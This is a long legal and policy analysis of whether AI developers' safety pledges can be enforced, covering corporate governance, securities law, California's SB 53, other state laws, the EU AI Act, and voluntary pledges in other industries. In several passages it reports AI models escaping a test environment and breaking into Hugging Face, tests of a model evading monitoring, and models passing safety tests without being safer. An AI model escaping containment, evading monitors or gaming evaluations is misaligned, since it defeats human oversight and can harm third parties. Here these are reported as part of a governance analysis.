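|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
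| Too early to determine | 2 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

Many of the ratings are "presumed" because outsiders can see so little. For example, the group presumed that directors had completed their annual training on their legal duties, because nothing suggested otherwise.

One of the three "potentially noncompliant" ratings was for the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The group's main evidence was the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. These decisions look careless in hindsight, but they don't show that a director put profit before the mission, and it is unclear whether any director knew about them.

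The other two ratings concerned resources and independence. The reviewers found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated staff to help it oversee the business, and it had no chief executive. They also thought most directors had business ties that might affect their judgment. The Foundation's first annual report was coming due in late October, as was the appointment of a second director who would sit only on its board.

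Testimony at the Musk trial is OpenAI's best evidence that its Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not pushed back. OpenAI also said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in. This evidence is good, although nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or for how long.

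Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony, describing the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation has no role in safety. But under the agreements, supervising safety is the Foundation's most important remaining power.

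Bonta's November lawsuit over the break-in relies mainly on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so he doesn't have to prove what the directors were thinking.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company generally have to act for the benefit of its stockholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's rule on safety decisions goes further by removing stockholders' financial interests from the balance.

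Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares can sue over a failure to balance these interests. Members of the public can't, even if the company's conduct affects them. At the $500 billion valuation that Public Citizen cited in September 2025, 2 percent of OpenAI would have been worth $10 billion. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so a modest investment fund or a few early employees could qualify.

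Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose an outside reviewer tells Anthropic's board that a model is too dangerous to release, and the board releases it anyway. If the directors read the review, discussed it and recorded a plausible reason for disagreeing, a judge would almost certainly let the decision stand. The stockholders would have a better case if the directors had refused to read the review.

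The law also protects directors from personal liability. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest are not considered disloyal or in bad faith merely because they fail to balance these interests, and owning shares does not by itself create a conflict. Companies can therefore usually protect directors from paying damages, which leaves a court order as the main remedy. Few stockholders are likely to spend money seeking an order that would delay the company's next product. No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for striking the wrong balance.

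### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic isn't a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as Bonta and Jennings supervise OpenAI's. Its closest equivalent to the OpenAI Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the structure Anthropic described in 2023, the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority.

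If Anthropic ignored a pledge, the trustees could ask its executives to explain, use their power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and replace directors they had elected. Once those directors were a majority, they could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could work faster and more effectively than any lawsuit described so far. But electing directors doesn't let the trustees stop a training run themselves, and the directors they choose still have to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit.

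The public can't make the trustees act. In 2023 Anthropic said that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could enforce the terms of the Trust. It also said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and presented this as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement. This is a reasonable precaution against bad trustees, but the same majority could also weaken the Trust if it became too strict.

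### Securities fraud

Federal securities law bans false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares. It doesn't require a company to keep its promises, so an investor has to show that a statement about safety was false or misleading when the company made it. The investor must also prove that the statement was material, that the company intended to deceive investors or was extremely reckless, and that the deception caused a financial loss. These cases often fail because the investor can't prove one of those three elements.

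A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts have often found that codes of conduct are too general to meet this test. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund argued that HP had misled investors by promoting high ethical standards while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, ignored them. Hurd had resigned after an investigation found that he had broken the company's ethics code. The Ninth Circuit rejected the fund's argument, reasoning that the code was "inherently aspirational" and did not imply that everyone at HP always followed it. The court also doubted that investors would attach much importance to a code that HP had published because of securities regulations.

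The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and nearby states, reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules for Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Regulators then found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans. The court called the investors' case "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". It thought Cigna's statements were generic and noted that they came with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

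Investors have done better when a company made factual claims. In 2018 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a case against the jewelry company Signet, whose code stated that it made employment decisions solely on merit. Investors alleged that women at the company had to accept sexual demands from managers to advance. The judge stood by this decision after *Singh*, and Signet later paid $240 million to settle the case, which also included claims about its lending business.

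The case of Massey Energy is an even closer parallel. The coal company told investors that its mines had a low accident rate and that safety was its top priority. In April 2010, an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that Massey had misreported the accident rate and knew about serious safety violations. A federal judge in West Virginia let the case continue in 2012, and the investors eventually settled for $265 million. Both cases show that investors can plausibly rely on statements about internal practices, although neither settlement proved fraud.

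"We aim to develop AI responsibly" is therefore more like HP's code, while "our monitors review all internal use of the model" is more like Massey's accident rate. Most statements in a safety framework fall between the two, as they do under consumer protection law.

Vague wording also makes intent harder to prove. From the start of the case, investors must allege facts that make fraud at least as convincing an explanation as any innocent one. OpenAI could answer a claim over GPT-5.3-Codex by pointing out that it published its interpretation of the disputed table on the day it released the model. Even if that interpretation was wrong, publishing it makes the error look more like an honest mistake than a deception. Internal messages like Brockman's notes would make this defense much weaker.

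Investors who sue must also show that the false claim caused them a loss. Suppose an investor pays $100 each for 1,000 shares in a developer that claims to monitor all internal use of its models. A journalist reveals that it does no monitoring, and the shares fall to $80. If $5 of the drop came from a general fall in technology shares, the recoverable loss is about $15 × 1,000 = $15,000. But if the developer secretly skips a promised pause and its shares rise after the early launch, the investor has lost nothing, even if the launch was dangerous. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, doesn't have to prove that investors lost money, so it could bring a case that they couldn't.

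### How warnings to investors affect later claims

Before selling shares to the public, a company has to file a registration statement with the SEC that describes its business and the main risks. Anthropic went through this process in 2026. Someone who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for another reason.

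The law also normally protects companies that attach meaningful warnings to their predictions. Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection, but courts may still decide that a clear warning kept a prediction from misleading anyone.

If a company warns investors that it may revise its safety policy, they can't easily complain when it does. Anthropic would have a strong defense on this point even without such a warning in its registration statement. In February it had publicly dropped its promise to pause, so an investor who bought shares in November could hardly claim to have expected the promise to still hold.

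A warning gives much less protection if the risk has already happened. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue because the company had said security problems might occur when it allegedly already knew about a serious one. Similarly, a developer could mislead investors by warning that it "may" relax its security standard after it had already decided to do so. The warning also wouldn't excuse a false claim about which safeguards the developer was using at the time.

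Companies can also be liable for statements of opinion. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Supreme Court case about registration statements, a company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" can be liable if it doesn't believe this, or if the statement is misleading because it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, such as that the company did no tests or overruled the staff who did them.

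Warnings written for investors may also weaken other people's claims. An engineer who says she joined a company because its safety policy was binding may have to explain why she ignored a public filing in which the company said the policy could change. A customer who says he chose the company's model for the same reason may face the same question.

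## Do the new AI laws make a company's own safety framework binding?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the first American law specifically about AI developers' safety frameworks. Contract, consumer, charity and securities law all long predate such frameworks.

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, because California can penalize the developer for not following it. But the developer chooses what to write, can change it later, and can keep its most ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document. The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires developers to reduce severe risks whatever their frameworks contain.

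### What SB 53 requires

As enacted in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. It must:

- publish a framework on ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally;
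- implement and comply with that framework;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes the risk assessments it conducted under the framework and their results;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

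The duty to comply makes a pledge legally binding. If a developer writes in its framework that two outside firms will test every model, and only one firm tests a model, the developer has broken California law. This is true even if no customer read the framework and the model harmed no one.

The rule on changes is much weaker. A developer doesn't have to give advance notice, and no official decides whether its justification is good enough. It could relax a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change three weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the old version still applied on Tuesday, because the law requires developers to follow a framework they have published, so a cautious developer would publish the new version before releasing the model.

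SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about a developer's catastrophic risks, how it manages them, or whether it is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone isn't enough. The exemption doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. If a judge found that OpenAI had misread its own table when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the exemption might protect OpenAI's public claim that it had followed its framework, but OpenAI would still have failed to follow it.

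Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a developer that skipped a promised test on four models might face one penalty or four.

### Who can enforce it

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 gives whistleblowers a right to sue but creates no private right to enforce its other provisions. A customer who had lost money might try to sue under the ban on "unlawful" practices in California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff use that law to challenge violations of a statute the plaintiff couldn't enforce directly. No court appears to have decided whether a private plaintiff can do the same for violations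 of SB 53.

Employees are often the only people who know that a company isn't following its framework. SB 53 protects "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to act, or use a contract to stop them from reporting. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

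A covered employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

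Ambiguity is less of a problem for whistleblowers than for the attorney general. To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's table was correct. An OpenAI safety researcher who reported the same concern would need only reasonable cause to believe it, which the wording of the table would probably provide.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have gaps. An engineer who works on products and notices a broken promise may not be a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law might still help. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. A July 2025 draft would have protected contractors too, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but the final law refers only to employees.

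### When the framework is unclear

In a lawsuit under SB 53, a judge decides what the framework means, and the law doesn't tell judges to defer to the company's interpretation. This is a real change from a purely voluntary pledge. But the attorney general still has to prove a violation, which is difficult if the framework leaves the relevant decisions to the company.

A complaint by the Midas Project illustrates the difficulty. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, describes numbered risk tiers and lists four categories of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had not published tiers for GPT-5.6, in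 either its preview or full version, or for GPT-6 Astra.

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but argued that they then have to follow those rules. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

The wording is softer than the complaint suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so a missing tier isn't automatically a breach. The strength of the complaint depends on the category:

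- *Cyber offense and weapons.* The upper tiers closely match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did use to assess these models. Anyone who knew that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity could work out that it belonged in Tier 3. If leaving out the label was a breach, it was a technical one.
- *Harmful manipulation.* OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and defines no tiers at all. It would be very hard to show that it broke a promise here.
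- *Loss of control.* OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory too, but it also states, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. This is the strongest part of the complaint.

SB 53 puts OpenAI in a difficult position on loss of control. If it made these estimates, it should have published a summary when it released each model. If it didn't make them, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI's best answer is that it published the relevant results, such as those from its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring, under other headings. The law allows a developer to include its summary in a larger document. The Midas Project could reply that test results are not an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. That reply seems right, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

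Companies accused of violating a vague law sometimes argue that they had no fair warning of what it required. This defense would be weak under SB 53, because the company itself wrote the unclear parts of its framework. An honest mistake might still reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

### Writing a weaker framework

Suppose Developer A promises 200 hours of outside testing for each model, and Developer B promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both do 100 hours, Developer A has violated SB 53, but Developer B probably hasn't. A company can therefore reduce its legal duties by making fewer or vaguer promises.

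Lawmakers knew they were leaving the standards to the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain their approach. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

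The committee proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers were following their own frameworks. The final law does not require audits, only that developers describe their approach to using third parties. An earlier version would also have made developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use, which they now send confidentially to the state.

A company can't write as little as it likes. A framework that ignored one of the ten topics would not comply with the law. Very vague frameworks also get bad grades from outside groups and may worry business customers. But many frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, as Stelling and colleagues found, and the law gives companies little reason to make them more precise.

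SB 53 is more useful for preventing a developer from quietly ignoring a promise still in its framework. Before the law, a developer could do this without breaking any AI-specific rule. Now it must either follow the promise or publicly change it.

### Separate legal and voluntary documents

Companies can also avoid this duty by putting a promise in a different document. OpenAI has designated only its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53.

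The promise to halt development shows how much this matters. The table compares what OpenAI promises, in each document, about a model with the most dangerous cybersecurity abilities.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | Critical | Tier 3, with an almost identical description |
| Further development | OpenAI must halt it until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | OpenAI may approve it if the remaining risk is acceptable; no promise to halt |
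| Release | Requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Not allowed if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless further safeguards sufficiently minimize it |
| Models covered | Includes models still in development | Models OpenAI has released, and in some cases models it uses internally |

OpenAI may approve further development when the risk is acceptable, so a critic could fairly infer that it must stop when the risk is unacceptable. That inference is much weaker than an explicit promise to halt, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The Frontier Governance Framework also omits the requirement for misalignment safeguards that was at the center of the February dispute. OpenAI published this newer document three months after the dispute arose, so the same complaint would be harder to bring today.

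Anthropic made a similar division before SB 53 took effect, announcing that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The same announcement praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensifies. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Because that promise was in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could argue that SB 53 didn't require it to justify the change, though it did publish a justification.

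There are good reasons to have two documents. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while SB 53 covers any single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company might also refuse to publish ambitious goals if it faced a penalty for missing any of them. But having two documents also lets a company win praise for a strong promise while making a weaker one to the state.

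### Whether the voluntary document is legally exposed

SB 53 still partly applies to a document that a company calls voluntary. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. If Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy to be using a safeguard that it had switched off, it could face a penalty unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. General consumer protection law might also apply.

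As under consumer protection law, though, a sincere promise doesn't become a false statement just because the company later breaks it. OpenAI could therefore break its promise to halt without violating this rule, if it was open about what it had done.

A more ambitious argument is that the voluntary documents are themselves frameworks under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That definition fits OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and much of Anthropic's policy quite well, and it doesn't depend on what the company calls the document. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. OpenAI has made the argument a little easier by writing that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of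 how it makes decisions.

The companies would reply that the law requires "a" framework, and that each of them has published and clearly identified one. They could add that penalizing them for extra promises would discourage them from making any. Their argument is probably stronger, because the law lists what the required framework must cover, and the companies wrote their compliance documents to match. But the question is open, and a developer that broke a major voluntary promise would take a legal risk.

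### Why the Hugging Face incident reportedly fell outside SB 53

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the July break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

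The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. Stolen model weights and a loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires a disaster far larger than the break-in. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment, but they may have done so by exploiting technical flaws rather than by deceiving anyone. The category excludes tests designed to bring out this behavior, but that exception might not apply because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception.

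The duty to follow one's own framework is harder to rule out. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that "environments are continuously monitored" and that it runs models in isolation, with outgoing connections restricted by default. The models nevertheless reached the internet, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI was not doing what it had described. OpenAI could answer that these passages concern protecting its models from theft, that "by default" allows exceptions, and that the framework covers internal models only in some cases. These answers are reasonable, and they show how much a framework's qualifications can matter.

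On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. The Next Web noted that the company had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and that little time remained in the legislative session.

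The proposed amendment would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered a model that escaped and used someone else's computers without touching confidential data. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the specific request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

### New York and Illinois

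New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Both resemble SB 53, but they add more outside supervision.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has opened registration for large developers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could then have decided whether a model was safe enough, regardless of the developer's own framework. The governor and legislature later replaced that version with one that omits the ban and is much closer to California's SB 53.

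Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could settle many questions that outsiders can't, such as whether OpenAI estimated the risk of losing control of Astra. But if auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a vague framework will still be easy to follow. The audits would directly raise safety standards only if auditors could also find the framework itself inadequate.

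There may not be enough qualified auditors by 2028. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law also includes outside audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the proposal relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and will probably take several years to develop.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act instead directly requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties apply even if a company leaves them out of its framework.

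The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Following the Code is a simpler way for a company to demonstrate compliance, though it isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

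Signatories still make the first judgment about safety. They define their own risk tiers, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and promise to continue developing or selling a model only if its risks stay within that level. But they must send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, and the AI Office can disagree with their judgments.

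The rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't use its enforcement powers until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

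| Law | In force | Main outside check on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers must register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office can evaluate models and require changes |

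These powers make the AI Office the closest thing to an independent judge of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. But "acceptable" risk is as vague in the EU's rules as in developers' own frameworks, and the AI Office doesn't appear to have penalized a developer yet. The public may also learn little from its reviews. OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its framework for the EU, so officials may see important details that outsiders can't.

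### Enforcement so far and federal preemption

No public case appears to have resulted in a penalty under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). The title page of his office's November complaint against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53. Bonta could still treat a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. That law also lets him ask a court to order changes, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties.

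Congress could override all of the state laws, because a valid federal law *preempts* state laws that conflict with it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers must still follow SB 53 unless a court or Congress intervenes.

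The companies mostly want a national law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism" in June 2026, in which Congress would adopt the main protections in the California, New York and Illinois laws. At about the same time, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their safety tests. By late August, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected a national law no earlier than 2027.

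The effect of preemption on safety pledges would depend heavily on its details. An agency like the one Anthropic proposed could judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, which no state official can currently do under SB 53. But if Congress overrode the state laws and required developers only to publish their frameworks, California could no longer penalize a company for failing to follow the framework it published.

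## What made voluntary pledges hold or fail in other industries, and could AI pledges copy it?

Even under the new AI laws, developers largely write their own promises. Chemical companies, carmakers and clothing brands have done the same, and researchers have spent years studying the results. The more successful promises were specific, and someone outside the company could check them and penalize the company for breaking them. AI developers could copy most of those terms, but they have little reason to unless someone with bargaining power insists.

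### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In October 1989 the main US trade association for chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a program of six codes and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

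The codes required members to run certain programs but not to achieve particular results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. King and Lenox note that using less office paper could have counted. Members graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for doing too little.

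King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that plants must file with the federal government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began. Afterwards they improved no faster than nonmembers, and more slowly in some statistical models. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the program might have looked like a success without nonmembers for comparison.

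The slower improvement may have other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers, or the program may have led activists to put more pressure on companies outside it. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, though that result depends mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The evidence that members did no better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse.

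The program seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but didn't affect accidents in any other way. That is debatable, since a company under pressure might become more careful in general.

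One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI developers may be more likely to keep promises that also protect them, such as promises to secure their model weights, than promises to delay releasing a profitable model.

In 2005 the association began requiring members to get certified by outside auditors. The published version of the main study of this change, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members with nonmembers at 821 plants before and after 2005 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

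*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the early draft, describes two features of the program that may explain these results. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Also, by 2002, laws covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so nonmembers had to do many of the same things. The studies therefore suggest that outside checks may achieve little when they cover only procedure, as Anthropic's annual outside review does. They don't show that outside checks are useless in general.

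The program may still have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its program. If weak promises can protect companies this way, companies have less reason to make strong ones.

### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

The European carmakers' promise was much more precise. In July 1998 their association, ACEA, promised that by 2008 the average new car its members sold in the European Union would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer, down from 186 grams in 1995. The promise specified an official test, and governments collected the data. In *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999), the European Commission wrote that it intended to propose a law if the carmakers missed the target and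 were to blame.

The promise had two main weaknesses. First, the target was collective, so no carmaker had a number of its own to meet. Each had agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute, according to the text accompanying the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998). Second, the two sides could review the target if any of several assumptions made by ACEA turned out to be wrong. ACEA had assumed, for example, that suitable fuels would be available and that the promise would not put its members at a competitive disadvantage.

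The carmakers' average for 2003 was 163.7 grams, better than the interim goal of 165 to 170, but it fell by only 5.6 grams over the next four years. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives an average of 153.3 grams for 2008, after the largest annual drop in years. The carmakers had therefore cut emissions by about 33 of the 46 grams they had promised, or 71 percent. DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements, adjusts for a change in the test and gives 152.3 grams, still well above the target.

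Some of that progress might have happened without the promise. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, points out that oil prices reached a record in 2008, several countries had introduced taxes based on carbon dioxide, and carmakers knew a law was coming. Since all the major carmakers selling in Europe had made similar promises, there is no good comparison group.

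The law followed in April 2009. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and from 2012 made it pay for exceeding that target. The targets aimed to lower the average for all new cars to 130 grams, and later to 95. *Evaluation of Regulations 443/2009 and 510/2011 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (Kollamthodi, 2015) found that the average had already reached 126.6 grams by 2013. It credited the law with more than 65 percent of the reduction in emissions and the voluntary agreement with 22 percent. Those shares are rough, because fuel prices and national taxes may also have contributed.

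Another problem was that the law relied on a laboratory test, and cars' emissions on the road increasingly exceeded their test results. Largely for this reason, Kollamthodi found, the owner of a gasoline car could expect to save €1,330 on fuel over the car's lifetime, instead of the forecast €3,179. AI developers could similarly train a model to pass a particular safety test without making it much safer.

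The threat of regulation took a decade to work. T&E's *Mandatory limits reduce prices* argues that the voluntary agreement kept the European Union from setting binding standards in the meantime. A ten-year delay would be much more serious for AI, because developers release several major models a year.

### Clothing brands and the Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, reported that about 200 brands had signed the Accord, which covered more than 1,600 factories.

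Brands could choose whether to sign the Accord, but it bound those that did. They had to require their suppliers to repair hazards by fixed deadlines, and they had to negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable. The unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking these promises. They avoided the problem that defeated the workers who sued Wal-Mart, because the brands had made their promises directly to the unions that might want to enforce them.

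The unions used this right in 2016 to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. According to IndustriALL, the first case depended on whether the brand had enforced the repair deadlines and made the repairs affordable. That brand settled in December 2017. IndustriALL announced that the second settled a month later, agreeing to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for workers. The repair money averages at most about $13,000 per factory.

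The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records that both cases closed in July 2018. The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken its promises, and the brands' names remained secret. The cases show that a named claimant can get a company to pay for safety work without a final ruling. In return, the claimants had to accept confidentiality, which prevented shoppers from judging the brands for themselves.

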